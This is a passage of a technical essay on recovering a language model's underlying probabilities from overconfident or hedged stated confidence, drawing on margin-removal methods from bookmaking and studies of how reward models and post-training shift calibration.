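# Recovering a language model's underlying probabilities from stated odds distorted by training incentives

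## What is to be recovered, and what stands in the way?

A language model can attach a probability to its own answer, such as "Canberra, 95% sure." That number may match whatever estimate the model holds internally, or training may have shifted it by rewarding some ways of answering over others. Bookmakers' odds pose an older version of this problem because they combine an estimate of what will happen with a profit margin. Statisticians have several methods for removing the margin. Whether such methods could also recover a model's underlying estimate from its stated confidence depends on how similar the two cases are.

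A bookmaker quotes odds on each possible result of a football match. A researcher shows a language model the four options of a multiple-choice question, one at a time, and asks how probable it is that each is correct.

| | Bookmaker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | home win, draw, away win | A, B, C, D |
| Numbers given | 1.80, 3.60, 4.50 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 |
| The same as probabilities | 0.556, 0.278, 0.222 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 |
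| Total | 1.056 | 2.00 |

Exactly one result can occur and exactly one option is correct, so each set of outcomes is a partition, and coherent probabilities would total 1 in both columns. The figures are invented but typical. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models each option of exam-style questions as if it were the model's own answer. The confidences for a question's four options totalled between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the models were asked.

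### Odds and margins

Decimal odds are the total payout, including the stake, on a winning bet of one unit. A bettor who puts $1 on the home win at 1.80 gets back $1.80 or nothing. The inverse odds, 1/1.80 = 0.556, are the probability at which that bet would break even. The booksum is the sum of the inverse odds over all outcomes, and the margin is the amount by which the booksum exceeds 1. Writers on betting use "overround" for either. If the booksum is 1.056 and stakes are proportional to the inverse odds, the bookmaker takes in $1.056 for every $1.00 paid out, whoever wins, and keeps about 5.3% of the money staked.

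Real margins are about this size. In *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) found that the odds implied an average loss to bettors of 6.5% across 84,230 European football matches, falling to 5.6% by the 2021/22 season. *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025) puts the typical booksum below 1.1 for two-outcome UK football markets.

A booksum can exceed 1 without anyone adding a margin. On a betting exchange, bettors trade with one another, so no firm sets a list of odds with a markup. The booksum can still differ from 1 because of gaps between buying and selling prices, thin trading and differences of opinion (*Adapting Pairs Trading to Gambling Markets*, 2026). Similarly, the model's booksum of 2.00 might reflect a habit that training rewarded, or it might be plain inconsistency.

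### Stated confidence and the two stages of training

Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pretraining they adjust a network to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training they adjust it further, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual post-training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the example answers, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own answers. Both formulas treat "95% sure" as ordinary text, so its accuracy affects training only if the developer builds accuracy into the examples or the reward. Both also score each answer separately, so neither links the confidence in option A to the confidence in option B.

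Stated confidence is the probability a model writes in its answer. It differs from the generation probability, which is the model's internal probability of producing a given word and which outsiders often cannot see. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explained that post-training on human feedback could spoil the generation probabilities because it encourages a model to favour the answer people prefer, whereas pretraining encourages it to match how often each answer occurs. Yet the paper found that, for several assistants of that time, stated confidence tracked accuracy better than the generation probabilities did. Stated confidence is therefore not just a degraded copy of an internal number that a developer could look up.

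The quantity to recover is the model's underlying probability, the one it would state if no incentive distorted its answer. "Belief" is a convenient short name for this probability, whether or not a network really has beliefs.

### Scoring a probability

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that seven in ten of the answers it marks 70% are correct. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) recorded nearly identical average confidence from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol (97.9%) and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro (97.8%) on a quiz about charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was about right, since it answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but Gemini-3.1-Pro answered only 84.3% correctly and was badly overconfident.

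Expected calibration error measures such gaps. An evaluator sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the fraction correct in each band, and averages these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The average stated probability was 0.617 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, but the model settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. Confidence exceeded the success rate in every band, and the calibration error was 0.513. Part of that gap may come from the selection, since choosing problems for their high estimates tends to favor overestimates.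 The probabilities were still informative, since a solved conjecture had a higher one than an unsolved conjecture about 71% of the time.

A calibration error of zero does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can reach zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

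The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Stated confidence of 0.95 gives a score of 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. A guess among four options, stated with 0.25 confidence, scores 0.1875 on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the baseline for its multiple-choice test. On the 87 conjectures, ChatGPT scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by writing 0.5 every time.

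A proper scoring rule rewards probability reports so that the expected reward is highest when the report equals the belief. The Brier score is a penalty, but with a minus sign in front it becomes a reward of this kind. If the belief is 0.9 and the report is r, the expected Brier penalty under that belief is 0.9(1 − r)² + 0.1r², which simplifies to 0.09 + (r − 0.9)² and is smallest at r = 0.9. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, its expected value would be 0.9 − 0.8r, which falls from 0.18 at the honest report to 0.10 at r = 1. Training that fully minimised this second penalty would produce a model that writes 100% whenever its belief is above one half, so a reader could not tell a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.99.

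Proper scoring has two limits. A proper rule rewards a model for reporting its belief, however poor that belief is. And applying the rule to finished answers does not train the model to respond to it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the reports they scored may partly reflect the wording of the prompt and a habit of following instructions.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.20 for 0.9, 2.94 for 0.95 and 4.60 for 0.99. The same step in probability is a larger step in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. Several corrections are straight lines on this scale. One divides the log-odds by a fitted constant, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to stated confidence.

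### One report, two unknowns

The problem can now go into one line:

r = g(b, i)

The stated confidence is r, the belief is b, the incentive that training created is i, and the distortion function g is the rule that turns a belief into a report under that incentive. We can observe only r. If, for simplicity, we assume that the incentive adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, a report of 0.95 could come from a belief of 0.90 with a shift of +0.75, a belief of 0.95 with no shift, or a belief of 0.99 with a shift of −1.65. Asking more questions does not tell us which is correct, because each new report depends on another unknown belief.

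Getting a single answer from such an equation requires an identifying assumption, without which the data fit more than one value of the quantity sought. Bookmaking provides an example. The probability of an outcome multiplied by its odds is the expected payout on a unit stake, and Hegarty and Whelan show what follows if that payout is the same for every outcome. The football match then gives four equations, one for each of the three results and one because the probabilities sum to 1. There are also four unknowns, the three probabilities and the common payout. The solution is a payout of 0.947 and probabilities of 0.526, 0.263 and 0.211.

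If each result can have its own payout, there are six unknowns but still only four equations, so infinitely many solutions reproduce the odds exactly. One has probabilities of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, with payouts of 0.972, 0.936 and 0.900. The odds give no reason to prefer the equal-payout solution over the others.

The standard calculation is correct only if the bookmaker applies the same percentage margin to every bet, as Whelan and Hegarty (2025) write in *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets*. This assumption gives a unique answer, but match results are evidence against it. When Whelan and Hegarty sorted football bets into tenths by estimated probability, the least likely tenth lost 17% of the money staked and the most likely tenth lost 2%. In tennis, the losses were 23% and 3%. This pattern, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones,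 is called the favourite-longshot bias. Methods for removing the margin differ mainly in which assumption they use instead.

### Belief, success rate and best forecast

Suppose a model internally assigns its answer a probability of 0.9 but outputs 0.95, and its answers to questions of that kind are right 60% of the time. "The true probability behind the 0.95" could then mean any of three things.

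Someone who wants to know whether the model reports honestly, or what it would do if it acted on its own estimate, needs its belief, which is 0.9. A user deciding whether to rely on the answer needs the success rate, which is 0.6. The best available forecast is the probability that someone with all the accessible information would give for the particular question, and it may differ from both. For example, a specialist might be able to divide the questions into two equal groups, one where the model is right 95% of the time and one where it is right 25%. The average is still 0.6, but the best forecast for any single question is 0.95 or 0.25.

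In log-odds, the report is 0.75 above the belief because of the incentive, and the belief is 1.79 above the success rate because of the model's own error. A perfect method for removing the distortion would lower the report from 0.95 to 0.9, which would leave the model overconfident by 30 percentage points and improve the expected Brier score only from 0.3625 to 0.33. Recalibration, a correction fitted to known outcomes, would lower the report to 0.6 and the score to 0.24, but it would not recover the model's belief of 0.9. The specialist's forecasts would score about 0.12.

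So a good match with outcomes is not evidence that a method has found the model's belief. Khaitan and colleagues' 0.617 could be an honest report of mistaken beliefs or an inflated report of sound ones, and we cannot tell which by comparing it with the nine solved conjectures.

Work on betting seldom has to face this problem, because few people want the bookmaker's belief for its own sake. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) does distinguish the bookmaker's belief from the price and the probability of the event. But *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026), which compared ways of converting odds on 90,014 football matches into probabilities, scored those probabilities against the match results. That is a sensible test of a forecast, but it doesn't show that a margin-removal method recovers the bookmaker's belief, which the method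 would have to do to be useful for recovering a language model's belief.

### Direction and completeness

A bookmaker's margin distorts prices in a known direction. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* shows that, for an event that either happens or does not, a bookmaker who wants to avoid an expected loss sets each price, in the sense of inverse odds, at or above the believed probability, so each price is an upper bound on that probability. Applied to the football match, the same reasoning also gives lower bounds. The bookmaker's probabilities for the draw and the away win add up to at most 0.278 + 0.222 = 0.500, so the probability for the home win lies between 0.500 and 0.556. This interval is as wide as the margin, and finding it requires no assumption about how the bookmaker spread the margin over the results.

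Training offers no such guarantee. Raters who like confident answers would push stated confidence up, and a reward that severely punishes confident mistakes could push it down. Across the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, average confidence is sometimes above accuracy and sometimes below it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far too confident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. These gaps compare stated confidence with accuracy, not with what the model believes, so they suggest a push in both directions but don't establish it. Even knowing that the push was upward would help little when stated confidence is far above belief. If the four confidences in the opening example are treated as upper limits, the belief in option A could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

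A bookmaker also gives odds on every outcome, whereas a model usually rates only its own answer. Sánchez's answer form had room for one answer and one confidence score, and the prompt for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used test of expert knowledge, specifies the same two items. A single score is not enough to calculate a booksum, and if the question is open-ended, there may be no list of rival answers to supply the other scores.

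A researcher can ask a model for the missing probabilities, but its answers depend on how the researcher asks. When Tian and colleagues had an early ChatGPT model give four guesses with probabilities instead of one, its calibration error on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option as the user's answer instead of the model's own, the average total probability across a question's options fell from 198–315% to about 135–243%, even though the questions and options were unchanged.

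## How does training bend a model's stated confidence?

Post-training can change a model's stated confidence directly, by rewarding some confidence levels more than others. It can also do so as a side effect, when the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence but changes how the model answers. There is evidence for both, but only a few experiments change the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

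### Reward models favour high confidence

Training on human preferences starts with people marking the better answer in pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards answers with high scores. A common algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each step can move the model. During this stage the assistant learns from the reward model's scores rather than from people, so any quirk in the scores becomes an incentive.

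Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for a quirk of this kind. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. To each answer they added a line such as "Confidence: 9", with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so the number carried no information about the answer's quality. They then counted which version each reward model scored higher. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

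| How often the reward model preferred | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | The same model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| the better answer, with no confidence line | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| high confidence over low, on the same better answer | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| high confidence over low, on the same worse answer | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| the worse answer with high confidence over the better one with low | 59% | 52% | 31% |

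When two texts differed only in the number, both original models nearly always scored the more confident one higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. A misleading number outweighed the difference in quality about half the time. The bias was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, an assistant that can also serve as a reward model, which preferred high confidence in only about 60% of such pairs.

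The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores, so few raters can have chosen "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". Perhaps the reward models learned to favor assured wording and generalized this to numeric scores, which were rare in their training data. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it comes from human preferences.

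### What a different reward does

To test whether the bias matters, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The table's last column shows the result. They then trained assistants from two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, once with the original reward model and once with the retrained one. Both runs used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score.

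Calibration error was lower with the retrained reward model in all 24 comparisons (six test sets, two base assistants and two prompting styles), and the average fell from 0.388 to 0.307. Only the reward model differed, so this is the clearest evidence that a reward can shift stated confidence.

The size of the shift can be estimated from the published figures, because calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy if stated confidence exceeds accuracy in every confidence band. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Llama3-8B with the original reward model had an accuracy of 77.5% and a calibration error of 0.222, which implies an average confidence of 99.7%. With the retrained reward model, accuracy was 77.1% and calibration error was 0.121, so average confidence was at most 89.1%. The retrained reward model lowered average confidence by about ten points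 and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

In another variant, Leng and colleagues removed the confidence line before scoring the answer. They then raised the reward when high confidence went with an above-average score or low confidence with a below-average one. The calibration error on the same test was 0.046.

A change in calibration error is a poor measure of how far training pushed a model's stated confidence, because the error also depends on accuracy. Ordinary PPO, with no confidence prompts, raised the calibration error in only 11 of the 24 cases, partly because accuracy changed too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Adding accuracy to error, as above, gives an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The model became better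 calibrated because it was right more often, even though its stated confidence rose.

### Grading answers as right or wrong

Much post-training replaces the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this encourages guessing. If a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, giving it scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is 2% or 0.2%, so a model that maximises its expected score always answers, however unsure it is.

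Public benchmarks reinforce the habit of guessing because developers compete on them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. If a model responded perfectly to this rule, its decision to answer would reveal a belief above 0.9, whereas the same decision reveals almost nothing under ordinary grading.

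This argument concerns whether to answer, not what confidence to state. A reward based only on whether the answer is right gives a model no direct reason to inflate its stated confidence, but that confidence can still rise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model for its confidence only after this training.

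| | Share of answers wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, after training | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Six other test sets, before training | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Six other test sets, after training | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its Brier score equals its error rate, because each wrong answer gets a penalty of 1 and each right answer gets 0. After training, the model's Brier score matched its error rate on both sets of questions, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The trained model must have stated very close to 100% confidence almost every time, although its reward had never depended on stated confidence. The base model's stated confidence had been less extreme.

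Damani and colleagues trained another version with an added Brier reward, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03 instead of 0.37. That version also wrote confidences during training, so the two runs differ in more than the reward.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller change in Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Further training on right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics raised its calibration error on general reasoning tests from 0.469 to 0.515. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.344 to 0.315, but accuracy rose by nearly five points, more than enough to account for the improvement. Both experiments compare a model before and after a training run, so they show that confidence can rise without a reward for confidence, but not which part of the training raised it.

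### Effects on generation probabilities

Rewards can also distort the generation probabilities, as the following calculation shows. Suppose that for some type of question, A is the right answer 70% of the time and B the other 30%, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Let q be the model's probability of writing A.

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time, answer B is right the other 30%, and the model gives A a probability of q. Training on text that contains the right answers penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that comes next. The expected penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is largest at q = 1, where the model writes A every time.

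Early observations fit this account. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Tian and colleagues reported that preference training generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's generation probabilities. Both studies compare models before and after training, and neither comparison covers stated confidence.

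In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that on trivia questions, GPT-4 and ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than their generation probabilities, which were estimated from how often the same answer came up in ten attempts. GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for generation probabilities, and ChatGPT's errors were 0.068 and 0.140. Claude 1 was an exception on science questions, with an error of 0.265 for stated confidence and 0.216 for generation probabilities. Tian and colleagues had no stated confidences from before preference training, so the training may have distorted stated confidence too, but less than it distorted generation probabilities.

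Stated confidence can also be less well calibrated than generation probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.783 for its stated confidence and 0.497 for its generation probabilities. Neither measure is reliably closer to accuracy across models and tasks.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They started with Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it for another 1,600 steps on the same data using three different methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that strengthens answers scoring above the average of several attempts at the same question. The third, direct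 preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They measured confidence in classification tasks as the probability of the chosen label, and in other tasks as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one |
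|---|---|---|---|
| as released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| after GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| after DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Because the data and the number of steps were held equal, the large gap between 0.034 and the other results is good evidence that the training objective matters. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the original error of 0.163. More GRPO and DPO training slightly reduced the average error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The shared training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so supervised fine-tuning partly taught the model from known outcomes. All the figures measure generation probabilities, so they don't show how training affected stated confidence.

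Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how extreme the released model's probabilities were. They let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold. It did so for 25.0% of the questions with a threshold of 0.1 and 30.6% with a threshold of 0.9, so only about 6% of its answers had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, it looked up documents for 1.6% and 83.5% of the questions at those thresholds, so about 82% of its answers lay in that range.

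### Saturation

Stated confidence can saturate, which means that different cases crowd even more tightly into a few high values. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, 91.7% of the usable reports were 95% or higher. Two of the models never reported confidence below 50%.

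A scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", didn't solve the problem and disrupted the answers themselves, with five of the seven models falling below 5% accuracy. Cacioli suspects that this particular prompt was more at fault than verbal scales in general. He also used only the most likely output for each question, and notes that random sampling or a richer prompt might produce more varied numbers.

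High stated confidence can be accurate, and GPT-5.6-sol's was about right in the chart-reading quiz. Saturation becomes a problem when stated confidence stays high on questions the model gets wrong, as it did for Cacioli's models.

His study cannot show when the saturation arose. He dropped one planned hypothesis because the Llama 3 base model stated no confidence when given a question to continue. Damani and colleagues did get stated confidences from a base model, but a clean measurement from before post-training is still harder to obtain for stated confidence than for generation probabilities, which every base model has.

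Wang and colleagues studied the effect of training meant to correct models' habit of stating high confidence. They first sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers just as it did for right ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness plus a Brier reward for the confidence. Calibration error on mathematics tests ended at 0.145, compared with 0.344 for the untrained model, but the model stated few different confidence values per question throughout training. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

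Reinforcement learning updates a model only on the responses it writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push on any confidence value equals the probability of writing it, multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average reward, so a value the model never writes gets no push. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, and it writes either 0.95 or 0.60. The expected Brier reward is −0.3625 for 0.95 and −0.24 for 0.60, so 0.60 is better. If the model writes 0.60 half the time, the push towards it is 0.5 × 0.061 = 0.031. If it writes 0.60 only once in a hundred responses, the push is 0.01 × 0.121 = 0.0012, about 25 times weaker.

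Saturation slows the correction but doesn't block it completely. On the mathematics tests, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 72% for the original model and 82% for the one trained with the Brier reward. When Wang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to spread out the model's confidences and then applied the same reward, the calibration error was 0.086 instead of 0.145. The reward formula was the same in both cases, so the final reports also depended on how the model stated its confidence before the reward was applied. Knowing which reward a developer used is therefore not enough to determine the distortion function.

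The training experiments described here all used open models with at most eight billion parameters, which outsiders can retrain. Outsiders usually see only the finished version of a large commercial model. Scale AI, for instance, calculates a calibration error from the confidence that models state on Humanity's Last Exam, but outsiders cannot tell from this score what training changed unless they can compare it with an earlier version of the model.

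### Why no formula can undo saturation

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for three answers, although its underlying probabilities are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. A formula that corrects stated confidence must return the same value for all three, because its input is the same each time. The value with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the underlying probabilities, 0.83, which is still wrong by 0.23, 0.07 and 0.16. Adding parameters to the formula does not help, and neither does knowing the distortion function perfectly, because that function maps all three probabilities to 0.95.

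The loss also affects the ranking of answers. Before saturation, a user could have checked the answer with belief 0.60 first. Afterwards all three answers are tied at 0.95, and no formula applied to that number alone can separate them. Cacioli makes the same point when he treats saturation as a failure of the measurement itself, prior to any question of calibration. Methods that also use the reports on rival answers can break the tie, but only if those reports differ.

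Ordinary rounding is a mild case of the same problem. If a model rounds its reports to the nearest 5%, a report of 95% covers everything from 92.5% to 97.5%, or from 2.51 to 3.66 in log-odds. A correct formula would convert that interval into a range of possible beliefs that is still narrow enough to be useful. But when nine in ten reports are 95% or more, the range for a typical report may cover most of the scale.

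Digit probabilities can break the ties. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) used a probability-weighted average over all the digits that Qwen3-32B could have written, instead of only the digits it did write. The written confidences had at most 12 different values on any dataset, while the averages had at least 630. In one test, a user had to discard 39.7% of answers to reach at least 98% accuracy on the rest when relying on the written numbers, but only 28.1% when using the averages. The digit probabilities held some information that was lost when the model wrote a single number.

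The network's internal activations also show signs of information that the stated confidence has lost. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which probes, simple models fitted to those activations, distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well on questions where stated confidence was close to useless. Both approaches need access to the model's internals or its output probabilities, so neither can recover anything from the printed 95% alone.

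### Hedging in forecasts

So far the distortion has mostly been upward, but when models forecast events, researchers have reported that the stated probabilities are pulled towards 0.5. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The researchers found that the estimates were too cautious. An event with a true probability of around 0.85 might get a forecast of 0.6, and even when the outcome was certain, the model often wrote 0.95 on the grounds that something unexpected could happen.

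A stated probability of 0.95 therefore probably needs lowering if it is for an answer to a trivia question, but may need raising if it is for a forecast. Hedging lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, so it differs from a general shift up or down.

A model's stated confidence on a quiz is an assessment of its own answer, and a reward model may treat a low value as a sign of a poor answer. A forecast instead gives the probability of an event, so 0.1 can be as confident as 0.9, and a cautious forecast stays near 0.5. This difference could explain why similar training might push the two kinds of number in different directions, but that is a conjecture.

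Alur and colleagues suggest that preference training is the likely cause of the hedging, but they do not compare the same model with and without it. Stretching forecasts away from 0.5 improved accuracy for both their system and human superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best stretch multiplied the log-odds by 2.27 for the system and by 1.72 for the humans. Since the human forecasts involved no preference training, a gain from stretching does not by itself indicate that such training caused the system's hedging.

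Averaging may also contribute. The system combines ten forecasts for each question, and an average is less extreme than its most extreme members. If nine copies of the model forecast 0.97 and a tenth, which missed an important article, forecasts 0.50, the average is 0.92. That forecast would look hedged even if every copy had stated its underlying probability accurately.

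## How do the methods for removing a bookmaker's margin work?

Every margin-removal method assumes a rule for how the bookmaker turned probabilities into odds. The rule links an outcome's probability p to its inverse odds r, with one unknown number, such as a divisor or an exponent. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 determines that number and therefore every probability. The calculation needs only the odds for a single event. Lindstrøm's *implied*, a package for the statistical programming language R, contains eight such methods.

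The methods give different probabilities for a three-horse race with odds of 1.25, 2.50 and 10.00. The inverse odds are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, so the booksum B is 1.30. The 30% margin is about five times the usual one in football, which makes the differences easy to see.

### Dividing and subtracting

The multiplicative method, or basic normalization, divides every inverse odds by the booksum:

p = r / B

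The standard calculation, which assumes an equal percentage margin, gives the three horses probabilities of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. Every bet then has the same expected loss, here 1 − 1/1.30, or 23% of the stake.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, point out that an equal margin cannot be large when one outcome is very likely. If the favourite's probability is 0.9, a booksum above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 would push the favourite's inverse odds above 1, so even a winning bet on it would return less than the stake.

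The additive method subtracts the same amount from each of the n outcomes:

p = r − (B − 1) / n

In the race, this method subtracts 0.10 from each horse's inverse odds, leaving 0.70, 0.30 and 0. *Determining Bookmaker Implicit Probabilities*, a post on the sports statistics blog Matter of Stats, gives a rationale for using it in two-team matches. Suppose a bookmaker thinks he could be wrong by the same number of percentage points about either team, and wants to expect a profit even if he is. If he believes the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 and allows for an error of one point, he sets inverse odds of 0.91 and 0.11. The extra point is 1.1% of the favourite's probability and 10% of the outsider's, consistent with the post's derivation that the proportional margin on a 10% outsider is nine times that on a 90% favourite.

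Subtracting a fixed amount can reduce a small probability to zero or below, as it did for the third horse. The guide to Lindstrøm's package, on the R Project website, gives an example with six runners and a booksum of 1.25, where the two least likely runners get probabilities of −0.022 and −0.032. The guide also lists a formula by the betting writer Joseph Buchdahl, which weights the margin by the odds, as a separate method, but this formula simplifies to the additive one and produces identical figures.

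### Powers and odds ratios

The power method raises every inverse odds to the same exponent:

p = r^k

Since r is below 1, a larger k gives smaller probabilities, so a computer can search for the k at which they sum to 1. For the race, k is 1.50 and the probabilities are 0.716, 0.253 and 0.032. The favourite's probability is about a tenth lower than its inverse odds, and the outsider's is about two thirds lower. Vovk and Zhdanov published the formula in 2009 and attributed it to Victor Khutsishvili, though researchers often credit the method to a 2017 paper by Stephen Clarke and colleagues.

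Khutsishvili derives the power method from the way bookmakers price double bets, which pay only if two events both happen. When a bookmaker considers the events independent, he multiplies their odds. If he uses a single function f to turn probabilities into odds, then f(pq) must equal f(p)f(q), and the only functions from probabilities to odds above 1 that satisfy this have the form f(p) = 1/p^c. The inverse odds are then p^c, so the power method recovers p by raising them to the power k = 1/c.

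An equal percentage margin fails this test. With a 5% margin, an outcome with probability 0.5 gets odds of 1.905 instead of 2, so a double on two such outcomes has odds of 3.63. Applying the 5% directly to the double's probability of 0.25 would give odds of 3.81.

Vovk and Zhdanov call this model of a bookmaker very idealized, and the method departs from it by calculating a new exponent for each match. The argument requires the same function, and so the same exponent, for all the events that bettors can combine.

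The odds-ratio method, which the R Project guide traces to an article by Keith Cheung, works with odds in the statistical sense, p/(1 − p). It divides every r/(1 − r) by the same constant c. Solving for the probability gives

p = r / (c + r − cr)

For the race, c is 1.871 and the probabilities are 0.681, 0.263 and 0.056. The method subtracts ln 1.871 = 0.63 from the log-odds of every outcome. It therefore reverses a fixed addition to the log-odds, the simplest distortion function considered so far.

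A winning bet earns a profit of (1 − r)/r per unit staked, and at fair odds it would earn (1 − p)/p. The constant is the second profit divided by the first, so the method is exact if the bookmaker pays the same share of the fair profit on every outcome, which here is 1/1.871, or 53%. A winning bet on the favourite earns 0.25 instead of 0.47, and one on the outsider earns 9.00 instead of 16.84.

### Shin's model of insiders

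The economist Hyun Song Shin derived a method from a model of horse racing. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, describe its logic. A fraction z of the bettors are insiders who already know the winner, and the bookmaker, who can't tell them from anyone else, sets the odds that maximise his expected profit. A winning longshot is the most dangerous outcome for him because the insiders would collect a high payout, so he cuts the odds on longshots most. The inverse odds then satisfy

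r² / B = zp + (1 − z)p²

and solving this for the probability gives

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)r²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

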